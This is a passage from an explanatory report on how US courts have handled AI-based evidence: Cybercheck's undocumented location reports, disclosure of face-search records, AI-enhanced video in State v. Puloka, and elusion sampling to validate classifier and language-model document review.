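Mosher testified that the conclusions about Coleman and Farrey were 98.2 per cent accurate. The defence filing gave no details of how he arrived at that number. At a hearing in the summer of 2023 he said that nobody had peer-reviewed the software, but in another Akron case that October he said the University of Saskatchewan had. A judge ordered him to hand over the study. The 47-page document he sent to Donald Malarcik, a defence lawyer, seemed to be an instruction manual and contained no reviewer's name or findings. The university told NBC News that it had held a research contract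 with the company but had not created the document, and that nobody had submitted the research for peer review.

Mosher had produced neither a calculation nor a validation study to support the percentages, so a court had no more reason to believe 98.2% than 60%. This doesn't prove that the percentages were wrong.

### Two reasons for not keeping the data

Cybercheck did not preserve the data it used to create or locate cyber profiles, according to the filing by Coleman and Farrey's lawyers that NBC News reported. When the prosecutor asked Mosher at a hearing what the software stored, he said it did not index or collect data, because it was a data processor, not a data collector. His first reason for not keeping the data was the size of the files, and he also mentioned "governance and compliance".

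To go through 1.1 petabytes in 21 days, a system must read about 600 megabytes every second, and archiving that much data for each of 8,000 cases would be very expensive. But the report on Coleman and Farrey rested on only a few accounts and a camera. If the company had saved 10,000 items at a generous five megabytes each, they would have taken up 50 gigabytes, which is less than one part in 20,000 of the data searched and fits on a cheap memory stick. The accuracy calculation would have needed almost no space.

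A selective archive might leave out a trace of the suspect somewhere else at the time of the crime, which a defence expert would want more than anything in the report. The company could have reduced this risk by saving every result for the suspect's profile around that time, whether or not it fitted the police theory. Privacy rules might limit how long it could hold data about bystanders, but a court can restrict who sees such material, so privacy does not justify keeping no archive.

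The second defence was that any skilled investigator could repeat the search. But people delete accounts, websites remove pages, and owners replace routers, so an expert who searches two years later is examining different material. She cannot test repeatability or reproducibility, as ISO/IEC 27037 uses those terms, because both require the original input.

In a murder case in Midland County, Texas, Cybercheck linked Sergio Cerna's device to a wireless printer at the scene, with a stated accuracy of 97.25 per cent. Nobody could later find the printer. It might have been thrown away after the murder, or it might never have existed. A saved record of the connection would at least have given investigators an identifier to trace. The prosecution withdrew the evidence during a hearing because it lacked corroboration, and Cerna was later convicted on other grounds, according to the AI Incident Database.

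Other attempts to confirm Cybercheck's findings also failed. In Aurora, Colorado, Cybercheck identified a homicide suspect through a router, but detectives learned that the resident had no such router. Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation ended a $30,000 contract after receiving email leads that it could not verify. In Calgary, Canada, police technicians, who had the skills that the second defence assumes, could not read or analyse material that Mosher said he had found on the dark web, according to a prosecutor's email quoted in the Akron defence filing.

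The failures can't be used to calculate an error rate, because reporters and defence lawyers look for failures, and a lead that helped detectives find a witness might never appear in a court file. A tip also needs less documentation than trial evidence, since detectives can test it before acting on it. Akron paid $25,000 for a package of 50 cases and 40 hours of "real time intelligence", or at most $500 a case, and at that price even an unreliable source of leads might be worth having. But checking false leads takes investigators' time. Mississippi investigators used Cybercheck to look for a missing child, found the information false and located the child by traditional methods. And when a prosecutor offers the lead itself as proof that a suspect was at the scene, the defence needs the documentation behind it, even if the detectives did not.

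### What the courts decided

The reports were most successful in court when nobody challenged them. Summit County, which includes Akron, used Cybercheck in the murder cases of Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black without objection from the defence. At Black's trial, Mosher testified that the profiles of Black and the suspected driver were together at a party, then near the intersection where an 18-year-old woman was shot dead, then back at the party. The jury convicted Black.

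On appeal, Black argued that the method had never been properly tested. Because his lawyer had not objected at trial, Black had to show that the testimony had changed the outcome. The Ohio Court of Appeals assumed for the sake of argument that the testimony was improper and upheld the conviction in March 2024. Witnesses had seen Black leave the party and return with the driver, cameras had tracked the car, and Black had evaded the police for 19 months. The court therefore made no finding that Cybercheck works.

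The agreement with the witnesses and cameras would count in the tool's favour only if Mosher had not known the places and times beforehand. A processing record would have included what the police told him and the phone numbers they gave him. The numbers mattered because Black's half-sister testified that he had no personal mobile phone. If a number belonged to someone else, even a flawless search could have tracked the wrong person.

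After defence lawyers began to ask for the data and software, prosecutors in Summit County withdrew Cybercheck evidence from four murder cases. In 2023, a New York judge excluded it because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted. Two Ohio trial judges excluded it that year because material had not been handed over in discovery, the legal process by which one party must give the other material relevant to the case.

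In the first of these cases, Javion Rankin was charged with aggravated murder. His lawyers asked for the software, the sources that placed him near the scene, and the data behind the accuracy and strength values. The judge ordered the prosecution to provide them. The prosecution replied that it had supplied or would supply everything except the software, which it could not obtain. The judge excluded the report in June 2023.

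The second case concerned the brothers Demonte and Demetrius Carr. At a hearing six days before their murder trial, Mosher said he would not "blindly send" the information away, even under a protective order. In another case he had offered to spend days showing defence experts how the algorithms worked. The judge in the Carr case gave the state 48 hours to produce the material and then excluded the evidence.

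The Ohio Court of Appeals reversed both decisions in September 2024, but on narrow grounds. It held in *State v. Carr* (2024) that a trial judge must choose the least severe penalty that serves the purpose of discovery. The trial judge could have postponed the trial so that the parties could subpoena Mosher, or held a hearing on whether the expert evidence was reliable enough to admit. The brothers' lawyers had asked for neither a subpoena nor such a hearing, and had waited until two weeks before trial to raise the dispute in court.

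The Carr judges did not decide whether a vendor's code is "reasonably available to the state", the test for what Ohio prosecutors must hand over. They saw an argument that it is, because Cybercheck was made only for law enforcement. If a later court accepts that argument, police could no longer avoid disclosure by leaving the software with a private company.

A week later the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed the Rankin exclusion because the trial judge had done independent research, trying to replicate the report's results with Google and including images from the search in the written order. A judge may not gather evidence outside the record, so the search could not support the decision, whatever its results. The appeals court sent the case back without ruling on whether the report was reliable.

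Both disputes centred on access to software, but checking the results also required data. When New York's DNA laboratory finally disclosed its code, researchers could run the program on the laboratory's own validation mixtures. An expert who received Cybercheck's code could look for faults in the method, but could not rerun the search without the original data, which a subpoena could not produce if the company had never saved it.

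Cybercheck also figured in an arrest that led to a verdict in 2026. In 2023, New York State Police charged Edward Holley with murdering his former girlfriend, Megan McDonald, who had died in March 2003. *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reported that the police cited Cybercheck in the criminal complaint. Messages obtained by the broadcaster indicated that a police investigator and Mosher knew local prosecutors had concerns about the evidence. One obvious concern is that Mosher's method depends on smartphone apps that look for wireless networks, and hardly anyone carried a smartphone when McDonald died.

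The special prosecutor said in 2024 that she had "not relied" on Cybercheck. Fox News Radio's *Jury Acquits Ex-Boyfriend in 2003 Killing of Megan McDonald* reports that Holley's first trial ended in a hung jury. A second jury acquitted him on 18 March 2026 after 13 days of deliberation. Jurors told Nandy (2026, *Not guilty verdict*) that the case had "a lot of holes" and too little physical evidence. Their verdict was not a ruling on Cybercheck, but the police had used the Cybercheck report to support an arrest long before any hearing at which Holley's lawyer could have asked for its sources.

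## Face search and AI-enhanced video in two US courts

Police use face search, as they do Cybercheck, to find a name early in an investigation. A face search gives an outside examiner much more to work with than Cybercheck does, because police hold the original image and can save the list of candidates. In 2023, a New Jersey court ordered prosecutors to hand over the details of one such search. The following year, a Washington State court excluded a video that a murder defendant's expert had sharpened with commercial AI software, partly because nobody could explain or reproduce what the software had done.

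### From a blurred still to a list of candidates

A face search begins with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that is often a still from a security camera. An operator picks the frame and may edit it before the search. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) mentions changes to lighting, colour, detail and facial expression. The software then finds the face and converts it into numbers. The court describes these as measurements between points on the face, but many current systems use a trained model that produces several hundred numbers, which need not correspond to recognisable features such as the width of the nose.

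The software does the same for every photograph in a database and compares the results. One common similarity score is

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lists of numbers for the probe and for one database photograph. Two pictures of the same person usually score higher than pictures of two different people, but the ranges overlap. The software returns the highest-scoring photographs in order, and a human analyst decides which candidate, if any, to pass on to detectives.

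A face search program set to return the ten best candidates will return ten even if the person is not in the database. A threshold can remove weak candidates, but police may set it low to fill the list, according to a brief by biometrics expert Michael King, summarised in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). King also explained that the candidates' scores depend on the algorithm and are not statistical degrees of confidence.

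The number of false candidates also depends on the size of the database. Suppose a program wrongly accepts one in 100,000 photographs of other people at a given threshold. A search of a million such photographs will produce ten false candidates on average, while a search of 10,000 will usually produce none. An examiner who knows the error rate but not the database size can therefore conclude little about a particular search.

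### The search that led to Francisco Arteaga

On 29 November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950 and struck an employee with a pistol. Detectives sent a still from security footage to a state intelligence centre, where an investigator found no match but offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent all the raw footage to the New York Police Department. A detective there made his own still, searched the department's databases and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match".

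The two results do not necessarily conflict. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that Arteaga's photograph was in the New York system because of earlier convictions there. It may not have been in the system New Jersey searched. The New York detective also used a different still, and perhaps different software. Only a processing record for each search could show which difference mattered.

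Police in New Jersey put Arteaga's photograph in two arrays, each with five photographs of other men. The employee who had been robbed picked him out. So did the shop's manager, who was not there during the robbery but believed she had seen the robber on an earlier visit. Arteaga said he had been with relatives in New York State on the day of the robbery.

When his lawyers learned of the face search, they asked for thirteen items. Each one bears on a particular step:

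| Item requested | Step | What an outside examiner can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software name, maker, version and year | Comparison | Which program ran, and its known faults |
| 2. Source code | Comparison | Whether the program works as its maker describes |
| 3. Facial features used, and how much each counts | Conversion to numbers | What drives the scores |
| 4. Error rates and how the testers calculated them | Comparison | How often the program errs, and on what kind of image |
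| 5. Results in NIST's tests of face recognition | Comparison | How it performs beside other programs |
| 6. Original probe image | Choice of probe | Whether the face is clear enough to search |
| 7. Every edited copy, with a list of edits | Editing | Whether an edit produced the match |
| 8. Matched photograph with its score or rank | Scoring | How closely the program thought it resembled the probe |
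| 9. Scale of the scores | Scoring | What a given score means |
| 10. Candidate list, up to twenty people | Ranking | Who else resembled the robber |
| 11. Size, sources and upkeep of the database | Search | Whom the program could have found |
| 12. Analyst's report and notes | Human choice | Why the analyst chose Arteaga |
| 13. Analyst's name and training | Human choice | Whether the analyst was qualified to choose |

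The prosecution supplied items 8 and 10, with ten candidates for each still and a few handwritten notes. Many results contained two separate sets of candidates for the same probe, so the New York police had apparently used more than one database or more than one program. The defence could not find out why the sets differed.

An expert could not have rerun the search even with all thirteen items, because the list omits the model's weights, the threshold and a copy of the database as it stood in December 2019. It also omits the training data, which the defence's expert had called critical. Handing over a police database of faces would raise privacy problems, but police could keep a frozen copy and repeat the search while a defence expert watched.

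### "Only a lead"

The trial judge refused the request for the other eleven items in May 2022. In her view, the search had produced only a photograph that resembled the robber. The witnesses' identifications were the grounds for the arrest, and the prosecution did not plan to mention the software at trial.

The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed her decision in June 2023. It reasoned that if the software had suggested the wrong man, the witnesses could not have chosen the real robber, because his photograph would not have been in the array. Details of the search could also reveal weaknesses in the investigation or point to another suspect. The court drew on an earlier case in which a firearms expert changed his conclusion after using new imaging software, but said he had reached the new conclusion with an ordinary microscope. The software's reliability mattered in that case even though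 the expert did not formally rely on it.

A witness may also be unable to make up for a bad search because a face search picks out the people in a very large group who look most like the image. Any innocent person it suggests is therefore likely to resemble the culprit, and a witness who recognises that person provides weaker confirmation than one who recognises a suspect whom police found by unrelated means. The manager had also watched the footage two or three times before she saw the array, although she testified that she had been sure beforehand.

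The judges found the identification procedure flawed, but not badly enough to exclude the witnesses' testimony, as the defence had asked. The prosecution had called the value of the requested material to the defence "purely speculative", but the court answered that nobody could judge its value without seeing it.

### Trade secrets and protective orders

Vendors often object that disclosure would expose their trade secrets to competitors. A judge can address much of this concern with a protective order, which lets named people examine confidential material for the case and forbids them to share it or use it elsewhere. A judge can also inspect the material privately first, which may settle whether a document is relevant, but a judge working alone is poorly equipped to test software.

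A New Jersey court had already set out a procedure in *State v. Pickett*, a dispute over DNA software. The party that wants to withhold material must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a "particularized need", and the judge considers any supporting expert evidence, how specific the request is and how an order could protect the vendor. Arteaga met this test with his itemised list and a detailed expert declaration.

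The prosecution argued that the New York police held the records and that Arteaga should subpoena them himself. It did not claim that trade secrets prevented it from getting the information. The court ruled that the New York police had been part of the prosecution team, because they had run the search at New Jersey's request and had already supplied some of the results. The prosecution was therefore responsible for obtaining the rest. The Ohio appeals court, by contrast, left open whether prosecutors had to obtain Cybercheck's code from its vendor.

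Prosecutors in Arteaga's case later said they could not provide the details, largely because the match had been made in another state, and a protective order does not help when nobody can produce the material. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty so that he could return to his children, he told New Jersey Monitor. He left custody in November 2023, and no court examined whether the search was reliable.

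Tamar Lerer, who heads the public defender's forensic science unit and argued the appeal, said in 2024 that prosecutors in other cases were still telling defence lawyers to issue their own subpoenas. Some vendors also require police to sign non-disclosure agreements. In February 2022, New Jersey's attorney general asked for public comments on a statewide face-search policy, but no policy had followed by August 2024.

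### New Jersey's highest court narrows the list

The dispute reached the New Jersey Supreme Court in the case of Tybear Miles, whom prosecutors charged with a fatal shooting in Jersey City in June 2021. A confidential informant watched footage recorded near the scene and gave police the Instagram username of a man he called "Fat Daddy". An officer ran the man's profile picture through a face search and reported "a positive match" for Miles. Several people who knew Miles later picked him out in other footage, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

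The prosecution gave the defence four pages of results from what seemed to be two searches. One list ranked Miles eighth of ten. The other had five different pictures of him in the first five places. A different database, program or edit could explain the difference, but nothing in the four pages showed which. The state police had no record of the request, and the public defender's office said it was unclear where the results had come from.

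Miles's lawyer asked for the same thirteen items that Arteaga had won, and the trial judge ordered all of them. On 24 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected applying the list automatically but kept much of its substance. Prosecutors must identify the software, its maker and version, the database and the operator, and provide key performance figures, including public documentation of error rates. They must also show how police used the software, including the original probe, any edited copies and the photographs the search returned. The court expected this to be the minimum in most cases. It also held that Miles was entitled to challenge the prosecution's argument that the informant's tip would have led police to him anyway.

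Defendants must now make the showing of need set out in *Pickett* to obtain source code and other proprietary material. Miles had not made that showing, and his lawyer conceded that he did not know whether the code would help. Miles can ask again once he knows more about the software.

For most defendants this is probably a reasonable trade. They can detect a bad search from the edited probe and the full candidate list without seeing any code. The provision on error rates is weaker, because a vendor's public figures may not cover pictures like an Instagram profile photo. The court also let the trial judge decide what should happen if prosecutors cannot produce the records. Arteaga's victory had been useless to him because of that problem.

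The ACLU of New Jersey called *Miles* one of the first rulings of its kind from a state's highest court. The ruling helps only defendants who find out that police used face search. Resch warns in *Digital Parallel Construction* that some AI steps appear in neither the police report nor the material given to the defence. A New Jersey jury might not hear about the search either, because officers generally may not testify about why they put a defendant's picture in a photo array unless the defence raises the matter.

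### Two ways to enlarge a picture

An analyst who edits a probe image changes the face that the software looks for. In *State v. Puloka*, the defendant wanted to show the jury an edited video. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting in King County, Washington, and claimed self-defence. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone, but the video was blurred and low in resolution. Puloka's expert enlarged and sharpened it with machine-learning software from Topaz Labs and processed it further in Adobe Premiere Pro.

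Conventional software enlarges a picture by interpolation, which uses a fixed formula to calculate each new pixel from nearby recorded pixels. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022) describes three common methods. Nearest neighbour copies the closest recorded pixel. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of four pixels, and bicubic interpolation uses sixteen.

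Suppose a new pixel lies a quarter of the way from a dark pixel with brightness 40 to a lighter one with brightness 200. Nearest neighbour gives it the value 40. Along a single row, the bilinear calculation is

$$0.75 \times 40 + 0.25 \times 200 = 80.$$

An outside examiner can repeat this by hand. None of the three methods adds detail that the camera did not record, but they do affect how a picture looks. Nearest neighbour leaves jagged blocks, while the other two can blur edges or put a faint halo around them. Programs may also weight the neighbouring pixels slightly differently, so an examiner needs to know both the program and the method used.

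The developer of a video enhancement model typically makes degraded copies of sharp pictures and trains the model to turn the copies back into the originals. When the model later receives a blurred video, it fills in the kind of detail that went with similar blurs in its training data.

The difficulty is that different scenes can produce the same blurred picture. Imagine that a camera merges sixteen tiny patches of a scene into one pixel by averaging their brightness. If all sixteen have brightness 100, the pixel is 100. If eight have brightness 50 and eight have brightness 150, so that a sharp edge runs through the area, the pixel is also 100. In symbols, if $D$ is the loss of detail in the camera and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two different scenes, it is possible that

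$$D(x_1) = D(x_2) = y.$$

The model receives only $y$, so if it always gives the same output for the same input, that output must be wrong for at least one of the scenes. Neighbouring pixels and other frames can narrow the possibilities, but where more than one remains, the output depends on what was common in the model's training data.

### What the experts said in *Puloka*

The defence's expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, had worked with video since 1993 and described himself as a videographer and filmmaker, without forensic training. He said the software had added sharpness, definition and smoother edges. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, he did not know what videos the developer had used to train it or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary". Resch reports in *When AI Invents the Pixels* that he could not produce logs or settings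 showing exactly which operations he had applied.

Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst, testified for the prosecution that the enhanced video had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, that some objects had changed shape and colour, and that the software had removed recorded information and added new information. The software had also made it impossible to tell how the phone had stored each frame. Phone video keeps some frames whole and rebuilds others from earlier or later ones, so an analyst needs to know whether a detail belongs to the moment shown.

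The sixteenfold increase in pixels proves little by itself, because any method that makes a picture four times as wide and four times as high has the same effect, including the methods Fredericks approved. The altered shapes and missing information were better grounds for concern, because the enhanced video conflicted with the original in places.

On 29 March 2024 the judge excluded the enhanced video. Washington uses the *Frye* test, which requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted in the relevant field. The judge took that field to be forensic video analysis, not video production, and found that its members had not peer-reviewed the Topaz method, could not reproduce it and did not generally accept it. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* adds that the defence offered no court decision or publication approving such evidence.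 The judge also found that the video would not reliably help the jury and risked causing confusion and a time-consuming "trial within a trial" about the model.

The choice of field probably decided the outcome, since film-makers use such software routinely. The choice was still sensible, because film-makers want a convincing picture, which may not be the accurate one a jury needs. But general acceptance is only an indirect guide to accuracy. Neither side presented a test on footage of a known scene, so the hearing did not establish how often the software gets details wrong.

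Puloka lost little evidence when the court excluded the enhanced video, because the original was already before the court and his other expert could work from it. A jury convicted him in May 2024, and he was sentenced to life without parole. When Resch reviewed the subject in December 2025, he knew of no published US decision that had approved generative enhancement as trial evidence.

### Recording how an image was processed

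Fredericks relied partly on SWGDE's resizing guidance, which advises caution with machine learning because it can be hard to identify what a program did and to repeat the steps accurately. The guidance does not ban such methods, though its warning may have sounded broader in court.

The general rules are in SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines*, which the group still listed among its published documents in August 2026. An examiner must preserve the original, work on a copy and present the result as a processed image. The notes must let a comparably trained person understand the steps and extract comparable information from the picture. The guidelines leave the amount of detail to depend on how people will use the image. For a disputed video, a record that meets this standard should include:

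- the untouched original file and its hash value;
- every step in order, including exports and changes of format;
- the name and version of each program and, for a trained model, a hash of its weights;
- the settings for each step, including any random seed;
- the image as it stood after each step.

The order of even simple edits can change the result. If an examiner adds 100 to a pixel with brightness 200, on a scale that ends at 255, the value is capped at 255, and halving it gives about 128. Halving first and then adding 100 gives 200. The intermediate images would show where the cap erased differences between bright pixels. The examiner should save them in a lossless format, because SWGDE warns that an image loses quality every time someone saves it with lossy compression, which ordinary JPEG files use.

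The record should also cover attempts that the examiner rejected. If an examiner tries twenty settings and keeps the one that seems to show a gun, the final settings alone do not reveal that choice. Courtroom monitors often resize a picture to fit the screen, which alters it again. SWGDE therefore recommends preparing exhibits at a known magnification and having the original and the enlarged version ready to compare.

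If Puloka's expert had kept all of this, a prosecution expert with the same software could have reproduced the enhanced video, perhaps pixel for pixel, and confirmed that nobody had retouched it by hand. She still could not have determined from the record whether a sharp edge in the enhanced video had existed in the scene.

She could shrink the enhanced frames to their original size and compare them with the recording. A large mismatch would show that the model had changed what the camera recorded, but a close match would not confirm the added detail, because many different sharp pictures shrink to the same blurred one. Testing the model on footage of known scenes could measure how often it turns a phone in someone's hand into a pistol. That rate would help a court decide how far to trust the software on similar footage, but the court would need other evidence, such as footage from a second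 camera closer to the scene, to establish what this person was holding.

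## Document review by classifier in civil litigation

US civil courts have been able to check classifiers without access to the model, by sampling the documents a classifier discards. This works because a lawyer can open a discarded email and read it. Video software is harder to check, because nobody can return to a shooting to see whether it drew an edge in the right place.

Each side in a civil lawsuit must search its own files for documents that the other side has asked for, and a large company may have millions of emails. In technology-assisted review, lawyers read a small number of documents, the seed set, and label each one relevant or irrelevant. A classifier learns from the labels and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant. The lawyers then label some of the documents it suggests, the classifier learns from the new labels, and the cycle repeats. The lawyers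 stop reading at a point set by a stopping rule, such as a minimum score or a run of batches with almost no relevant documents, and nobody reads the documents ranked below that point.

### Why a New York judge accepted the method

The first court opinion to approve document review by classifier appears to be Judge Andrew Peck's *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, from February 2012. Five women had sued an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. MSL had about three million emails to search and estimated that reading them would cost $5 each, or $15 million in total. Both sides agreed in principle to use a classifier but disagreed about how. MSL proposed to read only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, for $200,000, and Peck refused to approve a stopping point before anyone knew what the lower-ranked documents contained.

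Peck accepted classifiers mainly because the alternatives were poor. In a 1985 study, lawyers and paralegals used keywords to search 40,000 documents about a train accident. They believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20 per cent. Other researchers found that human reviewers agreed with each other only about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Peck also cited work by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, in which technology-assisted reviews were more accurate than full manual review, even though people read only 1.9 per cent of the documents on average. Grossman and Cormack cautioned that such reviews are not all equally good, so their result was a reason to permit classifiers in general but did not show that any particular one was reliable.

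MSL's openness also counted in its favour. Its lawyers agreed to show the plaintiffs every document they labelled during training, including the irrelevant ones, except for privileged documents such as confidential exchanges with a lawyer. Training would run for seven rounds of at least 500 documents each. MSL would then read a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents to see whether the classifier had missed anything important.

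The plaintiffs objected that nobody had set a limit on how many relevant documents that final sample could contain. Peck thought it was too early to set one, because a single "hot" document might justify retraining the software, while several repetitive ones might not matter. He also rejected their argument that the method had to pass the test for expert evidence at trial, because each email's admissibility would depend on its own merits, regardless of how MSL had found it. That reasoning is sound for the emails MSL hands over, but it gives no assurance about those the classifier excludes.

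That April, a district judge upheld the ruling (Norton Rose Fulbright, *US Judge Allows Use Of Computer Software For Assessing Relevancy*, 2012). In a 2015 opinion in another case, Peck called it "black letter law" that a party could choose classifier review for its own documents (quoted in Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, 2026).

### Recall and elusion

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a review finds. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Lawyers can measure elusion directly by sampling the discards, then use it to estimate recall.

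Suppose a company has 500,000 documents. The classifier flags 60,000, and reviewers find that 45,000 of these are relevant. Nobody has read the other 440,000. A lawyer draws a random sample of 2,200 from them and finds 11 relevant documents, so

$$\text{elusion} \approx \frac{11}{2{,}200} = 0.5\%.$$

If the whole discard pile has the same rate, the classifier missed about $0.005 \times 440{,}000 = 2{,}200$ relevant documents, and

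$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{45{,}000}{45{,}000 + 2{,}200} \approx 95\%.$$

Another random sample might have contained seven or sixteen relevant documents. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.25 to 0.89 per cent, or between 1,100 and 3,900 missed documents. Recall is therefore probably between 92 and 98 per cent.

The calculation uses the sizes of the piles, the number of relevant documents found and the labels on the sample. It does not depend on the weights, the model version or the threshold, and would work equally well if a paralegal had discarded the documents. An outside examiner can check the result without rerunning the model. This is particularly useful with a language model, which may sort the same document differently on a second run, because the sample tests the original sorting. However, the estimate applies only to this collection and does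 not explain why the model discarded a particular email.

### The *Broiler Chicken* protocol

In January 2018, Judge Jeffrey Gilbert issued an order detailing such a check in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a dispute over chicken prices. Grossman, whose research Peck had cited, signed the order as special master, an outsider the court appoints to manage part of a case.

Before the review, the order required a party that chose a classifier to disclose the name of the software and its vendor, how it would train the model, which kinds of documents it would include or leave out, and how it would control quality. General descriptions were enough. The other side then had seven days to raise concerns or suggest training examples. The order required a version number for keyword search software but not for the classifier.

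After the review, the party had to sort its documents into three piles and draw a random sample from each:

| Pile | Sample size | What the sample measures |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that the review identified as relevant | 500 | How many of them really are relevant |
| Documents that a person read and marked irrelevant | 500 | Relevant documents that people overlooked |
| Documents that the classifier excluded from human reading | 2,000 | Relevant documents that the classifier missed |

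Even a party that used human reviewers instead of a classifier had to check a sample of 2,500 documents that the reviewers had marked irrelevant.

The party then mixed the 3,000 sampled documents together and removed every sign of which pile each came from and any earlier labels. A lawyer who knew the case read and labelled them all. Blind review matters because every relevant document in the discard sample lowers the party's recall, so its own lawyer has a motive to call doubtful ones irrelevant. The protection is only partial, because the lawyer could work for the party under scrutiny and could even have taken part in the original review.

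If $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ are the sizes of the piles, in the order of the table, and $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the numbers of relevant documents in their samples, the order's estimate is

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{N_1 r_1/500}{N_1 r_1/500 + N_2 r_2/500 + N_3 r_3/2{,}000}.$$

In the company example, the piles contain 45,000, 15,000 and 440,000 documents. Suppose the blind reviewer finds 450, 10 and 10 relevant documents in the three samples. In that case, the review found about 40,500 relevant documents, its human readers overlooked 300 and the classifier missed 2,200, so recall is about 94 per cent. The simpler calculation did not account for human mistakes with the flagged documents.

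The other side and the special master received a table listing each of the 3,000 documents, its pile, and the blind reviewer's decisions on relevance and privilege. They also received the recall estimate and a copy of every relevant, non-privileged document in the sample that the producing party had not already handed over or set aside to hand over. An opponent can use these to recalculate the estimate and judge whether the missed documents matter. But the order did not require the producing party to hand over documents the blind reviewer had marked irrelevant, so the opponent has to trust those labels.

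Under the order, recall of 70 to 80 per cent was consistent with an adequate review, but no number was decisive. If the samples contained many new and important documents, the review had to continue. If the two sides could not agree whether the review was finished, the special master would decide.

The estimate also leaves out any relevant documents a party removed before the review began. If keyword searches keep only 80 per cent of the relevant documents and the review then finds 95 per cent of those, the overall recall is $0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.76$, or 76 per cent. The *Broiler Chicken* formula would still give 95 per cent, because the order assumes the collection has already been shown to be complete.

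### Wrong labels and rare documents

When elusion is low, a few wrong labels can greatly change the result. If the lawyer who reads the 2,200 discards wrongly marks one irrelevant document in 200 as relevant, these mistakes alone will produce about 11 "relevant" documents, even if the classifier missed almost nothing. Grossman and Cormack attributed only about 5 per cent of disagreements between reviewers to borderline documents and most of the rest to human error. A second reader who doesn't see the first reader's labels could catch many such errors.

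A second reader helps less if both readers apply the same narrow idea of relevance. Lawyers who train a classifier to ignore a certain kind of email will probably also mark that kind irrelevant when they check the sample, so recall will look higher than it is. To detect this, the other side has to see some of the documents labelled irrelevant.

A random sample is also a poor way to find a few decisive documents. If the discard pile contains ten emails that would settle the case, a sample of 2,200 has only about a 5 per cent chance of including any of them. The same problem arises with the firearms classifier described earlier, which missed 20 firearms among 39,422 unflagged pictures. A sample of 2,200 of those pictures would contain about one of them. With exactly one in the sample, the interval for recall would run from about 64 per cent to almost 100 per cent. An examiner would do better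 to add targeted searches, or to take a larger sample from the pictures that scored just below the threshold.

### Disputes over training labels

Parties often resist this kind of scrutiny. A federal judge remarked in an order in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* that the answer it gives is sometimes bad, and that parties and their lawyers "would rather not know". Parties can also argue that their choice of training documents is work product, the protected preparation that lawyers do for a case.

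Uber made this argument in 2026 against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10 per cent of documents relevant. Uber said the rate was low because its search terms were broad, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers had defined relevance too narrowly. Judge Thomas Hixson replied that there was "no real way to answer that question without data". He ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant in the first seed set.

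Hixson's answer on work product is persuasive. Producing a relevant document also reveals how a lawyer labelled it, so on Uber's reasoning no review would ever produce any documents. The sample is also large enough to be useful, because if the FTC agreed with all 300 labels, it could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the labels in that group were wrong. Hixson left Uber's recall target at 75 per cent because he considered raising it to 85 per cent impractical with the deadline 11 days away.

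### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review documents without a seed set. Lawyers describe the case and define relevance in a written prompt, which the model applies to each document. Because the prompt serves much of the same purpose as training labels, parties who once disputed the labels now dispute the prompt.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, which a California federal court decided in mid-2026, LinkedIn used Relativity aiR to review documents. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that the model made the final decisions on relevance, while people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs did not challenge this use of the model but asked for the elusion estimate, the error rate and the number of human checkers. According to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity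 aiR Denied* (2026), Judge Laurel Beeler refused because LinkedIn had met the disclosure terms that applied in the case and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in its production.

This is awkward for the plaintiffs, because an elusion estimate is one of the best ways to discover a deficiency. The New Jersey court in Arteaga's case had recognized a similar problem when it held that nobody could judge the value of the face-search records without seeing them. Beeler had reason to be wary of an open-ended audit, and the plaintiffs could have negotiated for the figures earlier. But LinkedIn was already checking samples, so reporting one percentage from them would probably have been little extra burden.

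A week later, the same federal district issued a much stricter order in *James v. Cerebras*, on terms that the parties had agreed. As eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes, a party that uses AI must disclose:

- the identity, version and hosting of each model;
- any filtering before the AI review, and the types of document that the AI will not analyse;
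- every prompt and setting, with any later change to a prompt marked up within three business days;
- the validation method and the size of the sample.

This is much closer to a processing record than the *Broiler Chicken* disclosures were. The order also calls for a sample of the discarded documents large enough to give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 2,400 documents. The expected elusion rate is no more than 3 per cent.

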